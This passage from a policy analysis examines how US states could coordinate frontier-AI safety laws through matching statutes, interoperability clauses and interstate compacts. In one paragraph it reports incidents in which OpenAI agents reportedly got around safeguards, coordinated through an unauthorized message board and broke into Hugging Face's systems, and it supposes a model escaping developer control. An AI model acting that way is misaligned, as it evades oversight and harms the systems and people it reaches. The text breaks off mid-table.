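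- California brings a successful enforcement case, or its incident summaries reveal a danger that the public didn't know about. Other states would then have results to learn from, as well as a text to copy.

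## Coordinating through matching laws and shared institutions

States can agree on a standard instead of waiting for one to spread. They can pass laws with the same wording, accept each other's audits, investigate companies together or put the same terms in their contracts, all without binding one state to another. An interstate compact, which would bind them, is a separate option. The non-binding methods answer much of the complaint that fifty sets of rules would be expensive. They are worse at keeping states aligned once one of them wants to move ahead, as California now does.

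### What fifty different rules would cost

Opponents of state laws object that companies would waste money complying with fifty sets of rules, and that compliance would take up the time of people who should be making models safer. No published study appears to have measured what companies spend to comply with the frontier laws, the oldest of which has been in force for less than a year. The best figures come from privacy law. In 2019 economists working for California's attorney general estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's privacy act. The estimated cost per company ranged from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for those with more than 500 employees. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost out-of-state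 companies $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

Very little of this applies to frontier models. Privacy laws cover a large share of businesses, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts "only a handful" of models above the compute threshold. The law firm cites projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but one company can train several of them.

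Suppose ten large developers each spent $2 million a year complying with each state's law, and nothing they did for one state helped with another. Fifty laws would cost each developer $100 million a year and all ten $1 billion, about 1 percent of the privacy estimate. That $100 million would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but a sixth for one with $600 million, which would be a serious burden. If the laws matched, and each state after the first added only $50,000 in fees, forms and copies, each developer would spend about $4.5 million a year instead.

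Small companies could still pay indirectly, because many startups build their products on the largest models. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), Engine makes this argument on behalf of startups but still expects SB 53 to add less cost than the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

The objection is much stronger for safety tests than for paperwork. If ten states each required a different laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices grow a virus, and each trial occupied a developer's biology team for six weeks, the team would need more than a year to finish. By then the company would probably have a newer model. Officials would also learn little from the later trials that they hadn't learned from the earlier ones. The burden therefore depends more on how the state laws differ than on how many there are.

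| Difference between states | Example | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter version of the same duty | 72 hours to report instead of 15 days | Small; it can meet the shorter deadline everywhere |
| An extra duty in one state | Illinois's yearly audit | The cost of one audit |
| Separate forms for the same facts | Registration in New York and Illinois | Small, but grows with each state |
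| Different tests for the same danger | Ten versions of a biological trial | Large, mostly in experts' time |
| Contradictory duties | One state requires publication of a detail that another requires companies to withhold | Impossible to obey both |

The three frontier laws differ only in the ways listed in the first three rows, but lawyers describe them in opposite terms. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois's law adds to "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The frontier laws are not yet a patchwork, though state AI law as a whole is, with its separate rules on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes.

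### Matching laws

A legislature can match another state's law by copying the parts that determine what a developer has to do: the definitions, the size thresholds, the topics a safety framework must cover and the contents of each report. It can still choose its own agency, fees and penalties without giving developers much extra work.

OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for states building the national standard before Congress does. Lehane wants every state to adopt the same core requirements for frameworks, incident reports and audits. He accepts that legislators add other provisions to win votes, but warns that too many would lead to "policy creep".

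Matching another state's law sometimes means giving up a clearer rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, specified that a developer is not responsible as the "frontier developer" for versions of its model that unaffiliated outsiders create. The enacted law omits that language, which brings its definition closer to California's, but courts may have to decide who is responsible for a modified open-weight model. The same amendment barred home-rule cities such as Chicago from regulating frontier models, so its drafters evidently favored uniform rules within the state.

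The bigger weakness is that matching laws diverge over time. If California passed AB 1, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would be a large frontier developer in California but not in New York or Illinois, and neither of those legislatures would have to respond. Judges can also read identical words differently, and might disagree about when a deceptive model has "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Uniform acts usually tell courts to consider the need for consistency among the states that enact them, and a frontier law could include the same sentence with no downside.

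### Model acts

A model act is a finished text that any legislature can adopt. The best-known drafter is the Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, whose members are lawyers, judges and legislators appointed by the states. A committee writes a draft, the full commission debates it line by line at two or more annual meetings, and the states' delegations vote. Legislatures don't have to act on the result, so the commission then has to persuade them to adopt it.

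The Uniform Law Commission's greatest success, the Uniform Commercial Code, appeared in 1952 and governed sales and lending in almost every state by the late 1960s. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which makes electronic signatures valid, spread faster and now applies in 49 states. Congress helped by passing its own signature law in 2000 and letting states replace much of it by enacting the uniform text. A federal law on frontier AI could include a similar provision, which would give states a reason to pass matching laws without taking away their power to legislate.

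The commission's slowness is a serious drawback for AI. A project begun in January 2027 could hardly finish before the summer of 2028, and most take longer, so the act might come too late to influence legislatures. The commission completed a privacy act in 2021, for example, but most states that passed privacy laws later copied the one Virginia passed that same year.

Regulators can act more quickly when they already have power over an industry. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of state insurance regulators, published a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. About half the states adopted it within two years, mostly without new legislation. Frontier AI has no equivalent group of regulators. New York's office can write rules for developers, but most states have no comparable agency. For now, the quickest way to produce a model act is probably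 to take the text that the existing laws share and correct their known errors.

### Legislators' groups and the September call

Legislators can also share drafts before they introduce them. Starting in 2023, Connecticut Senator James Maroney led a working group on AI that drew lawmakers from more than forty states. Members learned from the same experts and used similar definitions in bills on automated discrimination. Such a group can reduce differences in wording, but it can't guarantee the votes, and this one didn't save Colorado's law or Virginia's bill.

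States have found it easier to legislate on narrow subjects. An open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, lists deepfake legislation in 30 states and a comprehensive AI law only in Colorado. Legislators also find it easier to unite in opposition to a proposal. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act's preemption clause, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, organized the letter with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. Many of the signers would probably not vote for the same frontier law.

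On September 3, 2026, the lead sponsors of the three frontier laws made a much bolder appeal in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, under which companies would coordinate the pace of development until safety progress had clearly overtaken capability progress. The companies would negotiate the terms themselves, and third parties would have to be able to verify compliance. The five signers were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California.

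The lawmakers were reacting to recent incidents in which, according to a California State Senate press release titled *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, OpenAI agents got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The press release says the pact "would require" companies to act, but it would bind only those that agreed to join. The statement itself imposes no duty and sets no deadline, measure of pace or penalty. The signers acknowledged that a pact would not replace government action and said they were responding to the speed of events. Published accounts of the White House accord, signed 26 days later, mention no limit on pace.

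The statement doesn't address antitrust law. Competitors who agree to delay their products, even for safety reasons, risk a federal lawsuit. The Supreme Court exempts some private agreements from federal antitrust law, but only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. A joint statement by five legislators meets neither condition. A state that wants a pacing agreement could do more by passing a statute that authorizes it and has an agency oversee it than by repeating the appeal. Such a statute would have a better chance of meeting both conditions, although one state probably couldn't protect an agreement covering the whole country.

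### Joint action by attorneys general

Attorneys general have the most practice at working across state lines. In a typical multistate case, a few offices lead the investigation, share the cost of experts and negotiate for the rest. Each state brings its claim under its own law, and the settlement contains the same terms for all of them. In 2022 Google paid $391.5 million to 40 states that had accused it of misleading users about location tracking. The settlement also required Google to change its disclosures, which a joint letter could not have done.

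The method is limited for frontier safety because only the three states with frontier laws can enforce a safety framework directly. Attorneys general in other states could join a deception case if a developer falsely claimed to follow its framework, but they probably couldn't demand a better framework.

State attorneys general have directed most of their joint work on AI at Congress. In November 2025, 36 of them asked congressional leaders to reject a moratorium on state laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The next appeal, reported that September in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), asked for federal rules and is probably the one that Michigan's Dana Nessel and Arizona's Kris Mayes joined. The two positions are compatible if the federal rules set a minimum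 that states can exceed. Neither letter binds Congress, companies or the signers.

### The governors' group

When Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced his group of governors on October 1, 2026, he dismissed that week's White House meeting with AI executives as a "billionaire boys club", according to Sloan. He said that nothing Trump had done made the governors' work unnecessary. He also conceded that parts of his 2024 order on AI were "antiquated now", which suggests that detailed common rules could also become outdated quickly.

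The governors published their principles on November 22. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) explains that they came from its Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, led by Moore, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah. Two of the four are Republicans. The association wants the principles to make state frameworks more consistent and to inform the new Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, summarizes them roughly as follows:

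- The federal government handles national and international risks, while states protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use AI.
- Policy should support innovation and protect the public.
- Workers whose jobs AI disrupts should get help.
- Safeguards should match credible evidence of risk, and officials should review them regularly.
- Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other.
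- Rules should not favor large companies or keep small ones out.

The plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. In an interview, the four governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

The principles are not binding, even on the governors who wrote them. They matter politically because Cox and Braun have endorsed safety reviews in a year when the White House helped stop a frontier bill in Utah. But the first principle could cause problems for California. An engineered pandemic or an escaped model would ordinarily count as a national risk, so a developer could cite the principle to oppose state evaluators and emergency orders. States that want to keep those powers should say that they may act on national risks until the federal government does. Moore's own reasoning in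 October supports that position.

### Buying, reporting and auditing together

Some coordination needs only contracts and administrative agreements. States already buy together through NASPO ValuePoint, a cooperative purchasing program in which one state runs a competition and negotiates a master contract that others can join. A shared AI clause could require that the developer of the underlying model publish a safety framework, supply its latest audit and tell every participating state about serious incidents. A supplier that agreed would be bound by contract even in states with no frontier AI law.

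The Constitution gives states more freedom as customers than as regulators, and the White House recommended in March that Congress leave state purchasing alone. But in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from repeat violators of federal labor law, because the state was punishing conduct that Congress had reserved for federal regulators. AI purchasing terms are therefore legally safest if they concern the model the state is buying. States also often buy through resellers such as Carahsoft, whose sales material includes a summary titled *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A reseller can promise only what the developer has promised it, so the terms have to appear in both the state's contract with the reseller and the reseller's contract with the developer. These terms would not bind a laboratory that sells nothing.

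The states could easily share an incident form, because they ask for nearly the same facts. They could build one website that sends each report to every state entitled to it. State banking regulators did something similar in January 2008, when seven states began using a common licensing system for mortgage companies. Congress built a national licensing law around that system in July. A working AI portal might be just as useful to a future federal regulator.

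Illinois officials may not be able to share the reports themselves with other states. The Illinois General Assembly lets them pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", where the capital S suggests Illinois's own agencies. Officials in New York and California aren't on the list, so a lawyer could reasonably advise against sending them the reports. The legislature could fix this by adding the responsible agency of any other state that keeps such reports confidential. Confidentiality matters because a state without an exemption in its public-records law might have to release a report describing how a model got around its safeguards.

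States could share auditors too. California is building a registry, but Illinois only requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience with frontier safety experts. Illinois could presume that a firm on California's registry is competent unless there is evidence otherwise. Virginia, one of the five leading states in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), is studying independent verification organizations and could join later. Almost every state already does something similar for accountants, letting those licensed elsewhere practice without another license. Auditors might register wherever the standards are lowest, so each state should keep the power to reject a firm and should tell the others when it does.

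Insurance regulators go further and share examinations. The state where an insurer is based usually examines it, and other states can accept the report if that state's insurance department is accredited. Similarly, a state with few AI experts could require developers to submit their Illinois audit instead of commissioning another. It would then inherit that audit's limits, including its redactions.

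### How the interoperability clauses work

An interoperability clause lets a developer satisfy a state duty by following an equivalent rule from another government. All three frontier laws have one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the common procedure:

1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
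2. A developer that wants to rely on it files a declaration with the agency.
3. As long as the developer follows the federal rule, the state treats it as complying with the corresponding state duty.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duties the clause covers | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, framework and audits |
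| Agency that recognizes the federal rule | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency, in consultation with the attorney general |
| Accepts a federal rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts another state's rule | No | No | No |

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 48 hours, and New York recognized the rule. A developer that has chosen to follow the federal rule discovers an incident at 10 a.m. on Monday and reports it to Commerce at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The developer has met New York's ordinary 72-hour deadline but missed the federal one, so it has violated New York law. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If Congress had allowed five days instead, California could recognize the rule, since its own deadline is usually 15 days, but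 New York could not.

Illinois's clause is broader than the other two but harder to use. A federal rule qualifies only if it meets every condition in the statute, including equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. If a federal law had excellent incident reporting but no audits, following it would not satisfy any Illinois requirement, even the one for incident reports. The clause is also loosely worded. It deems a developer "in compliance with this Act" to the extent that the developer follows the federal rule, and a company might argue that this covers state registration and whistleblower protection. A court would probably limit the clause to subjects the federal rule addresses. A state that copies it should list the duties it covers and let the agency recognize a federal equivalent for each one separately.

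No current federal measure seems likely to qualify, because the June testing framework is secret and federal incident reporting is still being planned. The Great American AI Act draft would have come closer, but it defined an incident differently, and officials would have had to decide whether its definition was equivalent.

The clauses in the New York State Senate's text and in Illinois's do not require that the state also receive the federal reports. If Commerce kept the reports secret, the clauses could reduce paperwork but leave state officials unaware of incidents. Requiring developers to send the state a copy would fix this with little extra work. Morrison Foerster sees a legal benefit in the clauses, because they make a court less likely to find a conflict with a future federal law.

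### A clause that recognizes another state's law

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have deemed a developer compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. But the act would have stopped applying once federal rules imposed "overlapping requirements", and a weak federal rule can overlap with a strong state one. The clauses in the enacted laws are safer because they give way only to a rule that is at least substantially equivalent.

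A clause that recognized other states could combine the enacted procedure with some extra protection:

1. *Recognition.* The agency may recognize another state's law, duty by duty, if it covers the same developers and is substantially equivalent or stricter. The agency recognizes the text as it stood on a stated date.
2. *Election.* A developer files a declaration naming the law and the duties for which it will rely on it.
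3. *Copies.* The developer sends this state every report and audit at the same time as it sends them to the other state.
4. *Breach.* Breaking the recognized duty violates this act. This state's attorney general may sue, and the court takes into account any penalty already paid elsewhere for the same conduct.
5. *No circles.* The developer must perform the other state's duty itself. It may not rely on that state's own recognition clause.
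6. *Withdrawal.* If the other state repeals or weakens its law, stops enforcing it or loses it in court, the agency withdraws recognition and this state's own duty applies again after 60 days.

The fixed date in the first item matters because many state constitutions limit a legislature's power to adopt another government's future laws automatically. Without the fifth item, Illinois could accept compliance with New York's law in place of compliance with its own while New York did the same with Illinois's, and a developer could claim to satisfy both laws without doing anything.

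A state's AI clause should recognize another state's law based on whether that law protects people equally well, not on whether the other state offers recognition in return. The Supreme Court rejected such a reciprocity condition in 1976, in a case where Mississippi had refused Louisiana's milk because Louisiana had not signed a reciprocity agreement.

Under such a clause, a Massachusetts audit law could accept an audit done for Illinois, and a developer would pay for one audit instead of two. Massachusetts would receive the report and could still sue. If it wanted evaluators to test the models themselves, it could decide that Illinois's audit wasn't equivalent, so it wouldn't have to lower its own standard.

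### Whether industry sets the common standard

Critics can argue that matching laws let companies choose the weakest acceptable text in one state and then oppose anything stronger elsewhere as a departure from the norm. New York's experience is good evidence for this. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the original RAISE Act required developers to have safety protocols before releasing a model and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million for later violations. The final law cut those maximums to a tenth and no longer requires developers to publish their plans before release. Lehane's warning about "policy creep" would discourage the next state from restoring such provisions, and OpenAI is already opposing independent evaluations in Massachusetts.

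But states that align their laws do not always settle on the weaker standard. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline, which would have applied only when an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report on reasonable belief. New York also added an office funded by developers' fees, which the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents as an advance on California. Illinois then added audits, which OpenAI now includes among its core elements. Each state has kept most of the common text and made it somewhat stricter.

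It is hard to know how much of New York's retreat to blame on matching. Without California's text to copy, Hochul might have signed a stronger law, but she might also have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The charge against matching is most convincing as a warning about future state laws. CSIS sees "signs of an emerging consensus" among state bills on publishing safety frameworks, the duty that burdens leading companies least. If legislators treat that consensus as the most a state may require, companies will in effect have set the standard.

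States can reduce the risk by matching definitions, forms and test methods while leaving each legislature free to demand more. They can also raise the common standard together, and incident reporting would be a good place to start. If legislators in New York and Illinois introduced AB 1's wider definition of a critical safety incident in January 2027, developers would have one new definition to learn, and companies would find it harder to object that the change creates a patchwork of state rules.

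## Joining states in a binding compact

Matching state laws diverge because each legislature can change its own law whenever it likes. An interstate compact limits that freedom. It is a contract that each member state also enacts as a statute, and no member can change the terms alone while it remains in the compact. For frontier AI, a compact could give several states a shared incident desk and evaluation staff that would outlast any one governor. But it would be a slow way to write rules and would not protect the states from a hostile Congress.

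No legislator or scholar appears to have proposed an interstate compact on AI safety in 2025 or 2026. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "compact" to mean a bargain in which strong federal standards would leave state authority in place. States that wanted an AI compact would have to design it themselves, and they could learn most from their joint arrangements for insurance and carbon emissions.

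### How states make a compact

The Council of State Governments lists 270 compacts in its database, according to Every Vote Equal's *Interstate Compacts*, a chapter in a book by advocates of a compact on presidential elections. States usually make one as follows:

1. *Negotiation.* State officials or an association of regulators draft a text.
2. *Identical enactment.* Each legislature passes that text. If one of them changes an important term, it has made a counteroffer, and there is no contract until the others accept the change.
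3. *Trigger.* The compact takes effect once a stated number of states have joined.
4. *Commission.* About half of all compacts create a commission, whose members are typically appointees of the states' governors.
5. *Funding.* The members appropriate money each year, or the commission charges fees.
6. *Enforcement.* The Constitution forbids a state to pass a law that impairs a contract, including its own. If a member breaks the terms, another member can sue it, in the U.S. Supreme Court if necessary.
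7. *Withdrawal.* A member leaves in the way the text allows.

A state that joins a compact can lose the power to change its own laws alone. In the Columbia River Compact of 1915, Washington and Oregon agreed that neither would change its fishing laws for their shared waters without the other's approval. A similar clause in an AI compact would let Illinois veto an improvement to California's law.

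Some compacts don't mention withdrawal. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered one from 1953 that set up a commission to fight organized crime at the two states' port. About 70 percent of waterfront employees then worked on the New York side. By 2018, according to New Jersey, more than 80 percent of the work hours were on its own side, and it passed a law to leave. New York objected, but the Court ruled unanimously for New Jersey because, under ordinary contract law, either party can end an agreement that calls for continuing performance with no end date. The rule does not cover compacts that set boundaries or divide water.

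New Jersey won, but it took five years, so an AI compact should state its exit terms, which can vary widely. The Court's examples include a radioactive-waste compact that any member may leave and a Delaware River compact that no member may end alone for its first 100 years.

### When Congress has to consent

The Constitution bars states from entering into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has never applied those words literally, and three of its cases explain when states can make agreements without that consent.

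In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), Virginia tried to undo a boundary the two states had agreed on ninety years earlier, arguing that Congress had never approved it. The Court said states need Congress's consent only for agreements that tend to increase their political power in a way that could interfere with federal supremacy. It also held that Congress can consent by implication, and had done so here by using the agreed line for years when it drew judicial and election districts.

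*U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) matters most for an AI compact. Several states had set up a commission to audit companies that did business across state lines and to propose uniform tax rules. Congress had considered consenting and never did. The Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two, for these reasons:

- The members gained no power that they would have lacked without the compact.
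- They had not handed the commission any sovereign power, since each state could adopt or reject its rules.
- Any member could leave whenever it wanted.

The companies complained that acting together made states stronger against them. The Court replied that it mattered only whether states gained power at the expense of the federal government.

*Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985) concerned laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut that let banking companies from elsewhere in New England buy local banks on reciprocal terms. The Court doubted that the laws amounted to a compact, because the states had created no joint body and each could repeal its own law at will. By this reasoning, states that only pass matching frontier AI laws don't need Congress's consent.

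Congressional consent is still valuable because it turns a compact into federal law that overrides conflicting state statutes. It can also remove dormant Commerce Clause objections, which a compact alone does not do. But Congress normally consents by passing a bill, so an opposed president can veto it, and Congress can attach conditions. For example, Congress approved a New England compact on milk prices in 1996 and let the approval expire in 2001.

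### The insurance compact

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact began with the threat of federal preemption, which AI regulators would recognize. In the late 1990s, state regulators had to approve new life insurance products faster or risk being preempted, according to the Insurance Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement*. A company had to file each new policy separately in every state. Under the compact, the company can file once with a commission, which checks the policy against a uniform standard. The standard has the force of law in the member states, but only for products that companies choose to file this way.

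Colorado passed the compact in 2004. According to the Insurance Compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026), it became active in 2006, when 27 states with 40 percent of the country's premiums had joined. The commission took its first filings in June 2007. By the end of 2025, it had 48 members, including the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and had approved more than 15,770 products. The Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report* estimates that companies would otherwise have needed about 559,600 state filings, or roughly 35 per product. That is a large saving in paperwork, but it doesn't show whether the policies were better for customers.

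Members pay the commission nothing. Company fees brought in most of its $4 million of revenue in 2025, but they took a long time to cover its costs. The commission borrowed from the national association of insurance regulators from 2007 to 2012 and is due to make its last repayment in 2029.

A state that dislikes a standard can opt out of it and remain a member. First Consulting's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission* lists several states that have opted out of the standards for long-term care insurance, and Montana and Wyoming have opted out of those for disability income. States can also opt back in, and Arizona passed a law in 2025 to do so for long-term care. No member appears to have left the compact, probably because opting out is so easy.

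The commission can also make exceptions. Colorado asked for one because its law and binding court rulings barred insurers from charging men and women different rates for long-term care. The life insurers' trade association objected that the change would make the rules less uniform. The commission adopted it anyway in August 2026 by the required two-thirds vote, and Colorado did not have to opt out.

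The compact's worst setback also came from Colorado, in the state supreme court's 2020 decision in *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz*. The case concerned a $500,000 policy whose holder died by suicide about thirteen months after buying it. The commission's standard let insurers refuse to pay for suicides in the first two years, but a Colorado statute allowed this only in the first year. The court held that the legislature could not give an interstate commission the power to override a state statute. The right to opt out did not change this, because the improper standard would have stayed in force until the opt-out took effect. The court noted that compacts had overridden state law in earlier cases only because Congress had approved them.

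The commission now maintains that Congress implicitly approved its compact in a 2006 law that let the District of Columbia join. That seems a weak basis for 46 states' obligations, though *Virginia v. Tennessee* shows that courts accept implied consent. The Insurance Compact acknowledges that other states limit delegation in similar ways, so the same problem could arise there.

### The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative

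States in the Northeast avoided many of these problems by not forming a true compact. Their Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) limits carbon dioxide from power plants. Each state issues a fixed number of allowances, mostly through auctions, and a plant must hold one for every ton it emits. Plants can trade allowances across state lines. Legally, however, RGGI consists of separate state programs based on "each state's independent legal authority". A nonprofit company provides technical and administrative services.

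Nine governors began talks in 2003, according to RGGI's *Program Design Archive*. Seven signed an agreement in December 2005, the states published a model rule in August 2006, and the program started on January 1, 2009. The process took six years even though the states were neighbors and the agreement was not binding.

The original limit was also too loose. The Congressional Research Service's *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2019) explains that it was far above what plants emitted, partly because of the recession and a shift to cleaner fuels, so the states cut it by 45 percent in 2014. Later revisions have been slow. The states finished reviews in 2013, 2017 and 2025, and the last took almost four and a half years. *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) Third Program Review* (2025), from IETA, a business group for emissions trading, describes "months of silence" from the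 states during that review. The tighter limit they agreed on does not begin until 2027.

RGGI has nevertheless lasted and raised a lot of money. *Virginia is for Lovers, and RGGI is for Lower Energy Costs*, from Acadia Center, an advocacy group that supports the program, reports a 40 percent cut in power-plant emissions and $11.4 billion in proceeds. RGGI accounts for only part of the cut. The Congressional Research Service thought the emissions limit probably had little direct effect in the program's first decade, but spending the auction money on things like energy efficiency probably helped. It also cited a 2015 study that called the program as a whole the dominant cause of the decline.

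Members have come and gone with their governors:

| State | Joined | Left | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Founding member | End of 2011, under Governor Chris Christie | Returned in 2020 under Governor Phil Murphy |
| Virginia | 2021 | End of 2023, under Governor Glenn Youngkin | A state court ruled the exit illegal in 2024; returned July 1, 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | 2022, by regulation | November 2025, in a budget law | Courts had blocked it from ever joining an auction |

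Virginia and Pennsylvania both had legal problems because their executive branches acted by regulation. In Virginia, Youngkin's administration tried to repeal a program that the legislature had required by statute. Pennsylvania's executive branch tried to join by regulation, and a state court held in 2023 that this violated the state constitution. An AI compact would be much safer legally if legislatures voted on both entry and exit. Virginia's lawmakers seem to have drawn that lesson, because this year they wrote the state's return into law (VPM, 2026).

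Bloomberg Government's *Northeastern Climate Pact’s Growth Stalls as Pennsylvania Exits* (2025) noted that supporters once praised RGGI as a "White House-proof" way to cut emissions. The pact has outlasted several changes of president, and the states that have left so far did so because of state politics, including worries about electricity prices.

### A design for an AI compact

California, New York and Illinois are the natural founders, since they already have frontier laws with nearly the same definitions. Their compact could take effect when any two of them had passed it, so that one slow legislature couldn't hold up the others. Each state would keep its own law, penalties and attorney general. The compact would add the following:

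| Part | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Commission | One vote for each state, cast by the head of the agency that runs its frontier law |
| Incident desk | Open at all hours; one report counts as filed in every member state |
| Evaluators | One shared staff, which each state appoints as its own inspectors |
| Thresholds | Two-thirds of members propose a change; each state's agency adopts it or publishes its reasons for refusing |
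| Emergencies | Shared facts within hours; each state issues its own orders |
| Stricter laws | Always allowed |
| Exit | By statute, after 90 days' notice |

An incident desk with two people on duty around the clock needs 336 hours of work a week, or about ten employees once holidays and sickness are included. The compact would authorize members to share reports and require all of them to keep the reports confidential, which would fix the gap in Illinois's current law.

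*Evaluators.* The Multistate Tax Commission is a useful precedent because its auditors examine a company on behalf of several states at once, and many states that never fully joined the compact use its audit program. If the AI commission hired 30 evaluators at $500,000 each and ten desk staff at $200,000 each, it would spend $17 million a year. Three states that each did this alone would spend $51 million and compete for the same people. Developers' fees could eventually pay for the staff, but the insurance commission's debts suggest that fees may fall short in the early years, so the founding states should appropriate the first year's budget themselves. If they split it in proportion to the size of their economies, California would pay about $9.2 million, New York $5.2 million and Illinois $2.6 million.

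All three statutes fix the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. A commission vote to lower it would override a statute, which the Colorado court forbade. But the same court accepts delegation when a legislature sets the standard and leaves an agency to find the facts. It had earlier upheld a law that let highway officials change speed limits if a traffic study showed that the usual limit was unsafe. Legislatures could likewise let their agencies set the threshold anywhere from 10^25 to 10^26 operations if they find that models in that range can cause catastrophic harm.

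Suppose evaluators find in March 2028 that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. The commission votes in April to propose a threshold of 3 × 10^25, and the compact gives each agency 120 days to take public comments and decide, so the new threshold could apply by September. An ordinary California bill passed that summer would take effect in January 2029, and a review as slow as RGGI's last one would end in August 2032.

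*Emergencies.* If a developer reports at 9 p.m. on a Saturday that a model has escaped its control, the desk alerts a duty officer in each state by 9:30, and the officers hold a call by 11. The evaluators send all three states the same account of the facts by 9 a.m. on Sunday. Each state decides for itself whether and when to act, so California could act at 9:05 p.m. on Saturday if it had enough evidence. Requiring a vote first would be a mistake, because two distant states could then stop California from dealing with a laboratory in San Francisco.

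This procedure would have little force at first, because no state yet has a specific power to suspend a frontier model. California would gain one under AB 1, and the other members would need similar statutes. But the states could already share experts in an emergency. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined, lets a governor who has declared an emergency borrow staff from other states. It covers technological hazards, so Vermont could probably ask for California's evaluators without any AI compact.

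### Whether it would work without Washington's approval

The compact described above stays close to the one in *U.S. Steel*. More ambitious versions would be riskier without consent:

| Feature | Need for consent |
|---|---|
| Incident desk | Unlikely; each state can already collect reports |
| Shared evaluators | Unlikely; they would resemble the tax commission's auditors |
| Threshold changes that members may refuse | Unlikely |
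| Threshold changes that bind every member | Uncertain; the commission would hold part of each state's lawmaking power |
| Shutdown orders from the commission itself | Likely, or at least a serious risk |
| A ban on leaving for five years | Uncertain; members in *U.S. Steel* could leave at will |

A hostile administration would probably sue anyway, arguing that frontier AI is a matter of national security, so states that regulate it together encroach on federal power even if each could regulate it alone. That argument is stronger than the one the companies made about taxes, and no court has considered it. But the first Trump administration made a similar claim in 2019 against California's agreement to link its carbon market with Quebec's, and a federal judge rejected it the next year. The federal interest was arguably greater there, because the agreement involved a foreign government. The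 ruling doesn't bind other judges, however, because it came from a trial court.

Congress is a greater threat to the compact than the courts are. Without congressional consent, federal law could preempt the compact like any other state law, and the three-year freeze in the June 2026 House draft would have suspended most of the compact's rules on developing models. Even if Congress consented, it could later repeal its approval.

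The founders therefore shouldn't make their compact depend on Congress's consent. They probably shouldn't ask for it yet, since opponents could cite a refusal as evidence that Congress objects. They could instead include a second stage, in which the commission's votes would become binding if Congress ever approved. Congress did something similar for an Atlantic fisheries commission that had existed since the 1940s without direct power to enforce its plans. In the 1980s, Congress told states to follow the commission's plan for striped bass or face a federal fishing moratorium, according to Every Vote Equal.

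### Compact or matching laws

Matching laws are much quicker to start than a compact. New York and Illinois usually finish their regular sessions around early June, while California's legislature sits until September. If California amended the compact in August 2027, the other two would probably have to wait until 2028 to pass the same text. Hiring staff would take several more months, so the desk might open in late 2028 or 2029. That would still be faster than RGGI, but some supporters of California's bills fear that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

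| | Matching laws | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Each law takes effect on its own date | Nothing happens until enough states pass one text |
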